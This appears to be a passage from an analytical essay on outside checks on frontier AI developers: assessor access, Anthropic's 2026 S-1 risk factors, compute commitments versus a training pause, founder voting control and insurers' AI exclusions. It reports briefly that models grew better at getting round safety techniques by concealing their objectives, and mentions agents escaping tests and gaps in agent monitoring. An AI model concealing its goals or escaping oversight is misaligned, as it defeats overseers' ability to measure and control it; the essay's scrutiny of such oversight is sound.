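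thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither company has given the full access its promise implied, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Anthropic has compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's access depends on the company's continued consent, which gives it a reason to be gentle in doubtful cases.

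The arrangement can still produce unwelcome findings, as when METR published the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. If assessors listed what they asked to see and whether they got it, readers could better interpret a report that mentions no problems. That result would count for more if the assessors had seen everything they asked for than if they had been refused several times.

### What Anthropic told its investors

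Anthropic's share sale required it to describe its risks in a filing with the US securities regulator. The risk factors section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in that section, more than four times as many as in Meta's.

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might make it less able to measure their alignment (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It warned that models might develop too quickly for adequate safeguards. It added that more safety testing could weaken its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed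 Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

Length and alarming language are weak signals in risk disclosures. A company that omits a risk can face shareholder lawsuits if the risk comes true, but it loses almost nothing by listing too many, so lawyers include everything. Statements about what has already happened are more reliable because they are easier to prove false than statements about what "may" or "could" happen. The admission that models have become better at concealment is one such statement, and it agrees with what the UK AI Security Institute found independently.

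thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing the other way, as playing down the danger. The passages on existential risk are brief, and Anthropic makes clear that most of its slowdown proposals depend on the whole industry taking part.

### Why commitments make stopping harder

The filing also shows how much money depends on Anthropic's continued growth. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because the notes it had issued to investors rose in value along with the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure.

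Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists Anthropic's largest commitments as about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion to Amazon. About $70 billion is due within 12 months. Many of the cloud contracts require payment "regardless of actual usage", while most of Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned slower growth could therefore raise the risk of default under its financing agreements.

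How much financial pressure affects a decision to stop depends on what would stop and for how long. If Anthropic withdrew all its products for three months, it would, at its recent pace, lose about $17 billion in revenue and still owe suppliers about $17.5 billion. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive the interruption.

Pausing only the training of new models would be much cheaper at first, and might bring in money. In the third quarter, Anthropic didn't have enough computing capacity to meet customer demand and bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Some of the chips freed by a training pause could have served those customers. So the size of Anthropic's commitments is a poor reason to refuse a short pause in training.

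The pressure grows over several years. If the $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, which is more than its revenue of about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. It can meet those payments only if revenue grows, and customers may not keep spending more on models that have stopped improving. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, describes the company as asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

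Payment commitments like these could be a leading indicator of pressure to continue. A regulator could track the ratio of payments due in the next year to current annual revenue, which for Anthropic is about 1.0. A rising ratio would mean that the company could less easily afford to act if a model was dangerous, though it would not be evidence that one was.

### What investors can do

Shareholders can normally vote out directors, and large investors often obtain seats on the board. Anthropic's shareholders have almost no such power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share controlled by the co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so all the other voting shareholders together could not outvote them.

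The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, hold shares that generally carry no votes. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the founders' control begins to wind down if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

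This structure could protect safety, because investors cannot force the founders to release a model early, but it also means investors cannot force the founders to be more cautious. The lack of a shareholder revolt is therefore not evidence that shareholders are content.

Lenders have more formal power, since they can attach conditions to a loan and demand repayment when a borrower breaks them. These conditions usually concern debts and earnings, though a lender could also require an outside safety audit. Ordinary financial conditions discourage a company from halting its products for safety reasons, because a halt brings it closer to breaching them.

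Examples of investors using their power to influence AI safety are hard to find. In 2024, a union-backed proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines failed with about 37.5% of the vote. That is a large minority, but the proposal did not concern dangerous models.

In the best-known intervention by investors at an AI developer, Microsoft and others pressed for Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. The board had dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Whether safety concerns led to the dismissal remains disputed. The episode shows that people with large stakes in a developer may act quickly to reverse a board decision that suddenly threatens those stakes.

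### What insurers exclude and why

Insurers have a direct reason to estimate danger accurately, because they lose money when they get it wrong. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three US insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Berkley's wording was the broadest, covering any "actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the US industry, began offering insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover in January 2026.

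An insurer gives up very little by asking for permission to exclude a risk, so these requests are weaker evidence than refusing a profitable customer. Insurers probably did not foresee the Hugging Face breach, which became public about eight months after the requests. They were mainly worried about chatbots giving false information and about disputes over copyright and discrimination, and nobody had singled out agents escaping from tests.

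Anthropic told investors that after a catastrophe, any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the losses. It also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving". These statements concern the size of the possible harm and the insurance industry's inexperience, but do not indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

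An insurer may refuse a risk, or charge a great deal for it, without thinking that harm is likely. Take 1,000 businesses that each want $1 million of cover against an AI failure with a 1% yearly chance. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, total claims will almost never exceed $20 million. If all the businesses use the same model and fail together, there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill, and the insurer must be able to pay it. If holding money in reserve costs 8% a year, then, leaving out expenses and profit:

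| | Expected claim per customer | Cost of reserves per customer | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $10,000 | $1,600 | $11,600 |
| All fail together | $10,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 |

Each business faces the same danger, but the premium is almost eight times as high. A lack of past claims has a similar effect, because an insurer that cannot tell a 1% risk from a 5% one will either charge for the higher risk or decline to offer cover.

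Past exclusions also suggest that insurers exclude new risks out of caution. In the late 1990s many insurers excluded losses from the year-2000 computer bug, and few large losses followed, partly because companies had repaired their systems. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI with cyberattacks, which traditional policies at first covered implicitly. Insurers then excluded them, and a separate market for cyber insurance later developed. The article reports that some insurers are already drafting broad AI exclusions while others sell policies made for AI.

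The new policies could become a better signal than the exclusions. Armilla, which arranges AI cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, tests a client's model and then insures the client against the model's performance falling well below the tested level. The terms therefore depend on evidence about a particular system. But insurers rarely publish their rates for such cover, and a policy against a chatbot becoming less accurate gives no information about the risk of an agent breaking into another company.

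Comparing quotes would help show whether insurers charge high premiums because they think a model is dangerous or because they lack data. If an insurer charged twice as much to cover one model as another, for customers of the same size doing the same work, ignorance about AI in general could not explain the difference. It would be stronger evidence of perceived danger if a model's premium rose after its developer disclosed a breakout while premiums for rival models stayed the same. Regulators in many US states already review insurers' rates, so they could ask for these comparisons before the market is large enough to produce public prices.
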